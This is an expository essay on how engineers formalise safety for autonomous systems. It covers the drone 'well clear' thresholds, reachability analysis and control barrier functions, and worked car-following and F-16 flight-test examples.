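# How safety, risk and responsibility are turned into mathematics for autonomous systems

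## What "safety" means in different fields, and what a formula has to fix

Formalising a concept means replacing its verbal description with a mathematical definition that a machine can compute or a reviewer can check. Engineers who build autonomous systems (self-driving cars, drones, robots and other machines that make decisions without human control) have to formalise words that people ordinarily use loosely, such as "safe", "risky", "careful" and "responsible". A driving instructor can tell a pupil to keep a safe distance and trust the pupil to work out what that means on a wet road at night, but a braking controller needs a distance in metres or a rule for calculating one.

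Engineers have developed some safety rules that forbid certain physical states, such as contact between two cars, and others that limit the probability of a loss or its average size. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published driving rules with the aim that a car following them never causes a crash. Other researchers have tried to measure how much each party did to avoid or cause a collision. Regulators may ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For household robots, judging the danger of a knife in a gripper also requires knowing what a knife is and who is nearby.

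These approaches can give different results for the same situation, partly because their mathematics differs and partly because the fields that the formulas come from already used the word "safety" to mean different things.

### Definitions by field

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery design, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which allows some risk to remain. As Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues explain in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the standard describes how injuries happen in three steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot pan. A hazardous situation arises when someone comes close enough to touch it, and harm is the resulting burn.

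In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) applies the definition to artificial intelligence and separates risk from its acceptability. Engineers can estimate risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but they cannot measure whether it is acceptable. That is a social judgement, which depends on who is asked and what else is taken into account.

Computer scientists define safety much more strictly. In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually does. The programmer specifies what counts as bad, such as two processes writing to the same file at once. The definition doesn't involve probability or injury, and a single bad run refutes the claim that a program is safe. A program that does nothing is also safe in this sense, which is why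 Lamport needed liveness properties too.

A single piece of work can use both definitions without comment. Obi and colleagues begin with ISO's freedom from unacceptable risk, but their formal version is Lamport's kind of definition. It counts a command to a robot as safe if the robot passes through no foreseeable hazardous situation while carrying it out. "Unacceptable" is represented only by a severity threshold elsewhere in the program, set to "high" by default. The program refuses the command when a hazard reaches that threshold and cannot be prevented. The formal definition also covers only foreseeable situations, so a robot can enter a hazardous situation that nobody foresaw and still count as safe. Obi and colleagues recognize this, and their program hands the decision back to a person whenever it identifies a hazard for which it has no template.

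Control theorists, who study how to steer physical systems, keep Lamport's requirement that something bad never happens. They describe a system by its state, which for a car might be its position and speed, and the designer chooses a safe set of permitted states. The system is safe if it starts inside the set and stays there forever. Because a car cannot stop instantly, the set must exclude some states in which the car has not yet hit anything. For example, a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s can no longer avoid a crash.

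Vehicle regulation also tolerates some risk. Its test, including in the UN regulation on automated driving, is the absence of unreasonable risk, so much depends on which risks are counted. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is limited to hazards that arise from malfunctions. If a car mistakes a cyclist at dusk for a road sign while every sensor and chip is working as built, the standard does not cover the hazard. A companion approach called "safety of the intended functionality" deals with such cases, but Burton and colleagues noted that in 2019 it still concentrated on driver assistance and had little to offer for cars without an attentive driver.

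Safety can also mean perceived safety, people's sense of being safe near a machine. A robot arm that swings at someone's face and reliably stops five centimetres short won't injure anyone, but people won't want to work beside it. The hazards that Obi and colleagues adapt from ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, include psychological ones: fear, intimidation, invasion of privacy and violation of dignity. For bodily injury, designers of robots that share a workspace with people can use ISO/TS 15066, which tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can bear, as described in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Designers have less guidance on psychological hazards, for which limits would be harder to set.

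Feng and colleagues also discuss the distinction between safety and security. Traditionally, safety concerns random faults and unintended interactions, while security concerns deliberate attacks. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both.) The distinction is hard to maintain for a machine that moves about in the world, because an attacker who fools a car's laser scanner with pulses of light may cause the same crash as an unlucky reflection. They therefore define safety very broadly, as a system's ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent under faults, attacks, unusual environments and errors in its own model. A single formula for all of this is hard to imagine, and their survey gives a separate measure for each of the four properties.

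People with the same data can disagree about whether a robot is safe. Suppose a delivery robot brushes against a pedestrian's ankle once in ten thousand trips and leaves no mark. A machine builder may well pass it as safe. It is unsafe under Lamport's definition if contact counts as the bad event, and a control theorist whose safe set excludes contact will also call it unsafe. The only way to find out whether it is perceived as safe is to ask the pedestrians.

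### "Well clear": from a pilot's phrase to three numbers

Under the US flight rule 14 CFR 91.113, a pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The rule doesn't define "well clear" with a number, and human pilots managed without one. With a pilot on board, the meaning depends on that pilot's ability, judgement and preferences, as Hardy, Jack and Hoffler observe in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*. A drone has nobody on board to look out of the window, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, made up of sensors, tracking software and a display for the remote pilot. The engineers who design one need a definition of "well clear" that gives the same answer every time.

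*Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) cites an early definition of well clear, still in words, from a workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The workshop defined it as keeping a distance that would not normally cause either aircraft to begin a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. The distance must be at least that large, but not so large that drones disrupt the traffic around them by swerving away from everything within miles.

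For the shape of the boundary, engineers turned to TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners. Its basic quantity is tau, the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing, and so roughly the number of seconds until they are nearest to each other. Tau has a weakness. When one aircraft creeps up on another the closing speed is tiny, tau is large, and the two can be very near each other without any alarm; a sudden turn then leaves no time to react. TCAS therefore uses a modified version with a minimum distance D built into it:

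τ = (r² − D²) / (r · c) if r is greater than D, and τ = 0 otherwise,

where r is the horizontal distance and c the closing speed. Modified tau has the opposite weakness. It raises the alarm over aircraft that are converging fast but will pass miles apart. A second quantity corrects for this, the horizontal miss distance m, which is how far apart the two aircraft will be at their closest if both carry on in a straight line at constant speed. If d is their present horizontal separation as a vector and v their relative velocity, the time to the closest point is t = max(0, −d·v / v·v), and m is the length of d + v·t.

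In the version that RTCA Special Committee 228, the advisory committee that drafts American standards for these systems, published in 2017, a drone has lost well clear when three conditions hold together:

0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 seconds, and m ≤ 4,000 feet, and the difference in altitude ≤ 450 feet,

with D also set at 4,000 feet.

If a drone at 100 knots meets a light aircraft at 170 knots head-on and at the same altitude, they close at about 456 feet per second. Solving τ = 35 for r then gives roughly 16,900 feet, or a little over five kilometres. If one aircraft instead overtakes the other with a closing speed of only 20 knots, the boundary shrinks to about 4,600 feet. Plain tau would have put it at 1,200 feet, and D is included to correct this weakness. A drone therefore seldom loses well clear at the "4,000 feet" in the definition, and with fast traffic the 35 seconds matter far more.

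The numbers came from simulation and then negotiation. Johnson and colleagues describe how a US government research panel tuned candidate definitions until each gave a 1.5% risk that the encounter would become a near mid-air collision if nobody took avoiding action. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. More than one volume of airspace could meet this target, so the committee needed another criterion to choose a definition. One candidate had 30 seconds, 6,000 feet and 475 feet, plus a further time limit for aircraft converging in altitude. Another had 35 seconds, 4,000 feet and 700 feet. According to Inside GNSS's *RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules*, the committee chose the second because it did best at limiting resolution advisories, the urgent instructions that TCAS gives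 to airline crews.

The published standard uses a vertical separation of 450 feet instead of 700. Air traffic controllers accept 500 feet between an aircraft flying by sight and one flying on instruments, so under the 700-foot definition a drone could be at a distance controllers accept and still be in breach. The change may well be sensible, but the panel had tuned the definition for a 1.5% risk using 700 feet, and there is no reason to expect the 450-foot version to have the same risk.

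A second revision concerned the reason for the volume's size. The committee had made it large to avoid setting off TCAS in other cockpits, but TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so this reason does not apply to encounters with such aircraft. A larger volume also requires drones to detect intruders from farther away. Hardy and colleagues simulated drones that turn away from a head-on intruder at three degrees per second. Under the published thresholds, a drone flying at the most favourable speed had to begin its turn 3.38 nautical miles out. With a 1,500-foot threshold and no time threshold, it could wait until 1.52 nautical miles. A radar with enough range for the 3.38-mile turn is too heavy or too expensive for many small drones.

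Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, compared four smaller volumes with the published one over two million simulated encounters. They found no statistically significant difference in how well the avoidance system prevented near mid-air collisions, even against the much larger published volume. Drones failed to stay well clear in about 10% of the encounters that would have breached the boundary without the system. The choice came down to the pattern of alerts, which was best for the one candidate without a time threshold, a cylinder of 2,200 feet by 450 feet. The simulated sensors had no errors, and those of the smaller drones had unlimited range in the main runs, so the results are better evidence about the definitions than about how a real drone would perform. The candidates also had different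 risk targets: 5% for the two main ones, 7% for one that Chen and colleagues call "risky", and 3.5 to 4% for a larger and safer one. They describe these percentages as the likelihood of violating well clear, but the percentage rises as the volume gets smaller, so it makes more sense as the chance that a violation becomes a near mid-air collision. On either reading, the tolerated percentage had more than tripled since the first definition.

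For small drones, the same government panel arrived at a working definition of 2,000 feet by 250 feet. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that this definition was subject to further validation.

| Version | Time | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreed definition (Inside GNSS) | 35 s | 4,000 ft | 700 ft |
| Published standard, 2017 (Hardy and colleagues) | 35 s | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |
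| Preferred for traffic without transponders (Chen and colleagues) | none | 2,200 ft | 450 ft |
| Working definition for small drones (AOPA) | none given | 2,000 ft | 250 ft |

None of these numbers determines which aircraft must give way. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, under which crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. More than half of the first-round comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the agency reopened the consultation partly for that reason. It has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

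### The choices behind a formula

Anyone who writes a formula for safety has to make six choices, knowingly or not. Defining "well clear" involves all six.

A formula first has to fix the state, the list of variables that describe the situation. For well clear, these are the relative position and velocity of two aircraft. They don't include whether the other pilot has seen the drone, which a human pilot would want to know.

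A formula must also fix the dynamics, the equations that describe how the state changes from one moment to the next. These usually include a control input, which represents the actions the system can take, such as turning or braking. The simulated drones of Hardy and colleagues turn at three degrees per second. If they could turn more sharply, the distance at which they must react would change.

The designer must also assume something about how others will behave. The miss distance m is calculated as if both aircraft will fly straight on at constant speed, but real pilots turn. The reference software that Chen and colleagues used multiplies the horizontal threshold by 1.52 when checking whether to raise an alert, partly as a buffer against intruders that manoeuvre.

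How to treat uncertainty is also a choice, and engineers separate two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the world itself, as with a fair die, where no amount of study will reveal the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Habli gives the example of a diagnostic program that does badly on rare diseases because doctors know little about them and have seen few cases. In the well-clear studies, the spread of simulated encounters represents aleatoric uncertainty, while whether the simulation draws on the right encounters is an epistemic question. Johnson and colleagues had reason to doubt that it did, since earlier work had assumed aircraft that fly between airports along fixed airways, whereas many drones circle or sweep back and forth over a small area.

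Someone also has to define the bad outcome. For "well clear", it is a near mid-air collision, which serves as a proxy for an actual collision and has a cutoff of 500 feet. In a system safety textbook discussed by the specialist Peter Ladkin, Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses. She accepts that what counts as a loss has to be stipulated, since systems science cannot determine it.

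The last thing a formula has to fix is the threshold, which is how much of the bad outcome, or how high a chance of it, the designer will accept. The threshold is zero for Lamport, but it was 1.5% for the drone panel and 5% for later candidates.

In practice these choices affect one another. A designer who assumes the worst about other people may not need probabilities, and one who picks a milder bad outcome can set a stricter threshold. This is one reason two formulas with the same headline number, such as "99% safe", may have very little in common.

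### The semantic gap

A team that makes all six choices with care may still write a specification that leaves out part of what people wanted from the machine. Burton and colleagues call this the semantic gap. They describe the intentions behind a system as implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the explicit specification engineers build from.

They trace it to three causes. First, the surroundings are complex and keep changing, so nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet in a city, and the arrival of automated cars will itself change how people walk and drive. Second, the system is complex too, especially when it learns from data. Third, people hand the system decisions that used to require human interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. A driver's handbook can leave "proceed with caution" unexplained because the reader already knows how to be cautious. Without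 a driver, the specification has to cover every situation, including those where no option is completely safe.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty of specifying behaviour. When nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, a car can learn it from a million pictures. Engineers then don't have to specify the behaviour in advance, but they have to show that the learned behaviour is what anyone intended, with no specification to check it against. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human eye could not tell from the first, it gives 26% for a human being and 67% for a road sign.

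Designers can narrow the gap by making the machine's task easier. They can confine a car to mapped districts or to motorways in good weather, restrict learned components to tasks where an error does little damage, or install several kinds of sensor that check one another. Burton and colleagues say that such measures make the car less useful or more expensive. The drone engineers had a simpler problem, since two aircraft in open sky make a far simpler scene than a street, but they still needed several versions to define "well clear".

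### Is safety a consistent idea at all?

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has argued that safety is an inherently inconsistent concept, so no definition could fit everything people mean by it. His argument casts doubt on the assumption behind the semantic gap, that the specification falls short of a coherent intention.

If safety means freedom from risk, it is ambiguous, because "risk" has several meanings. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical ones: an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, its statistical expectation value, and the fact of taking a decision under known probabilities. A chemical plant that will almost certainly never explode, but would kill thousands if it did, has very little risk if risk means probability, and perhaps a great deal if it means expectation value.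 Everyday usage varies too. Banham (2020), in *Formalising the Language of Risk*, notes that "risky" expresses uncertainty about the outcome while "the risk of injury" expresses a likelihood, and that people switch between the two within a sentence.

Two tensions seem hardest to remove. One is between absolute and relative safety. Leveson defines a safe system as one that has no accidents, while ISO 12100 allows a few. People use the word both ways, insisting that a product is either safe or it isn't shortly after agreeing that nothing is perfectly safe. The other tension is between facts and knowledge. If engineers inspect a bridge, find nothing wrong and declare it safe, it may still collapse the next day from a flaw that no inspection could have found. Most people would then say that the bridge had never been safe, but that the engineers were right to call it safe given what they knew.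 Möller (2005) thinks the concept of safety is badly under-theorised, and refers to this second tension in the subtitle of *Analysing Safety: Epistemic Uncertainty and the Limits of Objective Safety*.

Engineering practice suggests that safety depends partly on knowledge. In *Safe Design*, Hansson examines principles that engineers follow in many fields, the first of which is to minimise the dangers inherent in a process as far as possible before adding protection against them. Such measures guard against hazards for which nobody has a meaningful probability. For example, an engineer who removes an explosive solvent from a process need not know how often it would have exploded. If these measures are part of what makes a design safe, then safety requires more than a low calculated probability of harm.

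One can reply that a formula need not capture everything people mean by "safety". Physicists define "work" in a way that leaves out most of what tires people, and this does mechanics no harm. Leveson's stipulated losses follow the same approach. Obi and colleagues also narrow the term, saying that they do not attempt a universal notion of safety and only want to keep a robot out of situations that somebody can foresee. Banham describes a working group that defined its terms systematically. An incident is a dangerous event, a near miss is an incident that could have led to harm but did not, an accident is an unintentional incident that did lead to harm, and a hazard is an identified source of danger. These definitions are open to dispute, but they are consistent with one another.

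This reply seems right about the mathematics. A stipulated definition can be consistent even if the ordinary word is not, and different formulas can serve different purposes. The reply is weaker outside the laboratory. A manufacturer who proves that a car never leaves its safe set, and then advertises it as "provably safe", has gone back to the ordinary word with all its tensions, and buyers will think they are being promised more than the theorem proves. The technical sense of "work" doesn't mislead people in this way, because they don't stake their lives on it.

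### Two cars in one lane

A single scene is enough to compare the formulas. Two cars travel in the same lane of a straight, dry road, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The front car starts to brake and slows at a constant rate until it stops. The rear car holds its speed for 0.5 s, the time between the front car's brake lights coming on and the rear car's brakes taking hold, and then slows at 4 m/s² until it stops. The rear car has no advance information about the front car's braking rate. In 90% of cases it is 2 m/s², ordinary braking for a traffic light. In 9% it is 4 m/s², and in 1% it is 8 m/s², an emergency stop near the limit of tyre grip. How large must the gap between the bumpers be when the front car begins to brake?

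The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Emergency stops are rarer in real traffic, where a car that braked fifty times on the way to work would not make one every other day.

The state consists of the gap and the two speeds. In the dynamics, the gap changes at a rate equal to the front car's speed minus the rear car's speed, and each speed falls at its braking rate until it reaches zero. The outcome for a given gap and a given braking rate can be calculated by hand. But the question has no answer yet, because several of the six choices are still open in this scene.

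| Choice | Given in the scene | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| State | gap, two speeds | whether the road surface or the traffic behind should count |
| Dynamics | 0.5 s delay, then steady braking | whether the rear brakes always deliver 4 m/s² |
| Behaviour of others | three possible braking rates | which of them the rear car has to be ready for |
| Uncertainty | 90%, 9% and 1% of braking events | how far to trust these percentages |
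| Bad outcome | nothing | any contact, a hard impact, or only a crash for which the rear car is to blame |
| Threshold | nothing | never, rarely, or not too badly on average |

The percentages involve both kinds of uncertainty. The variation in how hard the front car brakes is aleatoric, and the rear car has to allow for it. The 1% figure is an estimate, so it also carries epistemic uncertainty. If it came from a hundred recorded braking events that included one emergency stop, a true frequency as high as 5% could have produced the same data.

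## Safety as never entering a forbidden state

A designer who distrusts the percentages in the car-following scene can leave them out. The designer only needs to know that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², because a gap long enough for the hardest stop is also long enough for any gentler one. Control theorists build on this idea by requiring that a machine never enter a forbidden state as long as its surroundings stay within stated limits.

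The case for the requirement rests on the difference between a proof and a test. A company that drives its cars for ten million kilometres has tested only the situations that came up, and a crash may depend on a combination of speeds and distances that never occurred. A proof covers every combination within its assumptions, including those nobody has imagined. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider most simulation-based checking insufficient for this reason. Engineers must also state the assumptions behind a proof, so anyone who doubts one, such as the limit on braking, can measure it.

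Learned software has strengthened the case for this approach, because nobody can find the worst thing a neural network will do by inspecting it. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) therefore argues for a deterministic layer between the network and the motors that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. The safety proof then depends only on this layer and the physics of the vehicle, so retraining the network does not invalidate it.

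### Why avoiding a collision now is not enough

A car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes can slow it at 4 m/s² needs 20²/(2 · 4) = 50 m to stop. If a wall is 30 m ahead, the car will hit it even if it brakes fully and immediately. An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

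A designer therefore has to work with two sets of states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the larger one the constraint set. It contains every state that is acceptable in itself, here every state in which the car is not touching the wall. The safe set is the part of it made up of states from which some sequence of control inputs keeps the system inside for ever. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the constraint set is d ≥ 0 and the largest safe set is d ≥ v²/8. At 10 m/s the car must be at least 12.5 m away, and at 20 m/s at least 50 m. Wang and colleagues plot the same effect for a small vehicle on a race track, where the safe set shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises.

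A proof must show that the system never leaves the safe set, a property called forward invariance. This property depends on both the controller and the set. A car that starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s is inside the safe set, but it will leave the set half a second later if it doesn't brake.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

School physics is enough to compute the safe set for a car approaching a wall. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing safe sets, and it treats safety as a game between two players. The controller tries to keep the system out of the forbidden states, and the disturbance tries to force it into them. The disturbance represents everything the controller doesn't decide, such as a gust of wind or braking by the car in front.

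The margin l(x) measures how far a state x is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from x, if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. The controller can keep the system out of the forbidden states against every permitted disturbance if and only if V(x) is zero or more. In the example of the car and the wall there is no disturbance, so V is d − v²/8. For the car 30 m away at 20 m/s this is −20, which means that even with perfect braking the car would need another 20 m to stop.

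When time moves in small steps, the value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) },

where u is the control input and w the disturbance. The value of a state is thus its present margin or the best value the controller can secure one step later, whichever is smaller. A computer lays a grid over all the states, begins with V = l everywhere and applies the formula again and again. In the first pass, the states from which every move leads into the wall turn negative. In the next pass the states that lead to those turn negative too, and the doomed region grows backwards until it stops changing. In continuous time the formula becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name.

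Because "min over w" comes after "max over u", the disturbance is chosen in response to the control, which gives it the advantage. The wind doesn't literally react to the steering, as Bansal and colleagues explain, but one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and this ordering ensures that the calculation includes it.

The method gives the largest safe set that the assumptions allow, along with the best evasive action at every state, but the grid it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the three-variable car-following scene needs a million grid points, and a five-variable model needs ten billion. A drone described by 13 numbers, covering its position, orientation, velocity and rotation, would need 10²⁶.

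Faster hardware helps only with small problems. Engineers have usually spent minutes or hours computing V in advance and stored the result in the robot. Weekly and Bayen now solve a three-variable pursuit problem, with 51 grid points per variable, in 9 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, fast enough to recompute V while the robot is moving. A four-variable problem on an equally fine grid takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates in a controller running 30 times a second, and they acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For larger systems, engineers can split the problem into smaller coupled ones, as Bansal and colleagues report for drone models with six and ten variables, or train a neural network to approximate V. The network computes its approximation quickly, but its errors are hard to bound, which weakens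 the guarantee that motivated the calculation.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

With a control barrier function (CBF), the designer proposes a safe set instead of computing the largest one on a grid. The designer writes down a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly on that set, then checks a condition at each state.

The condition follows from how h changes over time. If f(x,u) gives the rate at which the state changes under control u, then by the chain rule h changes at the rate ∇h · f(x,u). The system can leave the set only by passing through its boundary, where h = 0, so it is enough that h not be decreasing there. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. The rule applies only at the boundary, so it gives a controller no guidance on the way there. Some earlier methods required that h never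 decrease anywhere, which is far too strict because a robot 100 m from a wall could never move towards it.

The modern condition lies between these extremes. It lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as the boundary approaches:

∇h · f(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so Nagumo's condition holds. If α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ, then h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. The function h counts as a CBF if at every state in the set at least one available control satisfies the inequality:

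sup over u of ∇h · f(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Suppose a robot that can set its speed at will is driving towards a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(h) = h. The distance falls at a rate equal to the robot's speed, so the condition limits the speed in metres per second to at most the distance in metres. The robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall, and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. If it starts 2 m away and always drives at the maximum allowed speed, it is 0.74 m from the wall after one second and 10 cm away after three, and it never reaches the wall. With α(h) = 4h, it could start at 8 m/s and brake much closer to the wall.

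A safety filter applies the condition to whatever the planner proposes. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise |u − u_planned|², subject to ∇h · f(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

If the planner proposes 1 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the filter leaves the command alone, and if it proposes 3 m/s, the filter returns 2 m/s. For many vehicles the rate of change depends linearly on the control input, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

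Filters based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually leave the planner's commands unchanged until V reaches zero, then replace them with the best evasive action. Wang and colleagues note that this switching restricts the planner least in principle, but can make the machine jerk back and forth if the planner keeps steering towards the boundary. The CBF filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly.

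Finding h is the hard part. No general method exists, and a valid h often describes a smaller safe set than the largest possible one. Ames and colleagues describe a useful construction that starts from an evasive manoeuvre such as hard braking. For each state, the designer works out what would happen if the machine began the manoeuvre from there, and sets h to the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre.

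### The gap between the two cars

This construction gives the safe gap in the car-following scene. The rear car's evasive manoeuvre is to brake at 4 m/s² after its half-second delay, and the worst disturbance is the front car braking at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20 · 0.5 = 10 m before its brakes take hold and another 20²/(2 · 4) = 50 m while braking, for a total of 60 m. The front car stops in 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 m. The rear car is never slower than the front car while they brake, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped, and the cars avoid contact if the initial gap was at least 60 − 25 = 35 m.

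For other speeds the barrier function is

h = gap + v_f²/16 − 0.5 · v_r − v_r²/8,

where v_f and v_r are the speeds of the front and rear cars. At 30 m/s for both, the gap has to be about 71 m. Doubling the required gap therefore takes only a 50% increase in speed, as the braking terms grow with the square of speed.

The 35 m figure depends heavily on the assumed braking limits. The table keeps both speeds at 20 m/s and the delay at half a second.

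| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car's braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 52 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² (slippery road, both limits halved) | 60 m |
| stops dead | 4 m/s² | 60 m |

The last row is physically possible, because a front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its tyres would allow. A designer who chooses 35 m has assumed that this won't happen. The "worst case" is always the worst of the cases somebody has decided to include, and leaving this one out makes a difference of 25 m.

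### Several properties under one name

The two-car calculation assumes that the front car does nothing worse than brake. If other people may do anything, a robot cannot guarantee that it will never collide, since someone can always drive into it while it is parked. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer ran into this problem in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, while proving properties of ground robots with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The prover rejected claims that had seemed obvious, so they had to decide what they meant by "safe".

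One provable property is passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. The robot keeps enough distance to stop before it reaches anything, and if something hits it anyway, the blame goes to whichever party was moving. This may guarantee little. In an example from Mitsch and colleagues, a robot that drives quickly onto a railway line and stops right in front of a train is passively safe.

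Passive-friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Suppose a forklift truck moves at 3 m/s, its driver takes half a second to react, and it then slows at 1.5 m/s². The truck needs 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 m to stop. A warehouse robot that crosses its path and halts 1 m in front of it satisfies passive safety but violates passive-friendly safety.

In the two-car scene, passive safety and the passive-friendly property differ in what they require of the front driver. If the gap is 20 m and the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. The front car is already at rest by then, so it has been passively safe throughout. The passive-friendly property would have required its driver to brake more gently, if the reason for braking allowed it.

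Both properties ignore which way the parties are facing. Mitsch and colleagues point out that their robot would try to stop even for an obstacle approaching from behind, and stopping makes it harder for the obstacle to avoid the robot. A proof may therefore show that a robot is "safe" in a sense that a bystander wouldn't recognise, so readers need to examine the property before the argument.

### Flight tests on an F-16

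Most work on barrier functions uses simulations or small robots. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report tests on a full-size aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test flight software. They completed 14 test points over five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, no one had used a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

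Their filter, called Guardrails, relies on an evasive manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began the turn immediately, and takes h to be the smallest margin to any limit during the turn, provided that the aircraft can complete it. Solving the usual optimisation problem would have required the gradient of this h, which is expensive to compute for a model with eight state variables. Guardrails instead blends two commands:

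command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · evasive command,

where λ is close to 0 far from the limits and rises to 1 at the boundary of the safe set.

A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ always remained below 1, so the pilot kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew at a geofence, a virtual boundary around restricted airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the other side. The longest test combined a fence, a floor and an acceleration limit, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

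The aircraft never crossed a fence or an altitude limit, but it exceeded the acceleration limits, which were 0.2 g and 4 g in the first test, by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded acceleration, not the measured one, on the assumption that the aircraft follows commands with a simple lag and no overshoot. The real aircraft did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues still report a success rate of 100%, which is reasonable if success means that the pilot came to no harm, but under Lamport's definition, exceeding a limit even once violates a safety property.

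Fourteen test points cannot establish a failure rate, and Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such filters commercially. The tests are still good evidence that the method can work on a fast, complicated machine with an uncooperative pilot. They also revealed problems that the theory doesn't rule out. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pressed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene rather far above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model had no equation for airspeed and the safe set didn't limit it, so an aircraft could slow dangerously without leaving the set.

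### Conservatism, infeasible constraints and model error

A common complaint about worst-case guarantees is that they make machines too cautious. When a car shares the road with others, the worst-case barrier condition requires it to choose a control that satisfies the inequality whatever controls the other drivers choose. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider this unnecessarily conservative among people who share the task of avoiding collisions. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, they propose barrier functions that divide up the task.

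In the two-car scene, leaving enough room for an emergency stop reduces the number of cars a lane can carry, though such stops happen in 1% of braking events. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a 35 m gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour. If the front car's braking could never exceed 4 m/s², a 10 m gap would be enough and the lane could carry 4,800.

Defenders of the method can reply that it is cautious mostly because of the assumptions. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if any controller can keep a bounded safe set invariant, then the function h describing the set is a CBF for some choice of α. The barrier condition itself therefore rules out no such set, and a designer who wants a less cautious machine can assume a narrower range of disturbances. Weekly and Bayen suggest doing this while the car is driving, by recomputing the safe set from the current road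 friction and the likely worst behaviour of nearby cars. This reply is convincing for friction, which a car can measure to some extent, but less so for other drivers, because any limit on what they will do is a prediction, and the guarantee no longer holds if a driver exceeds it.

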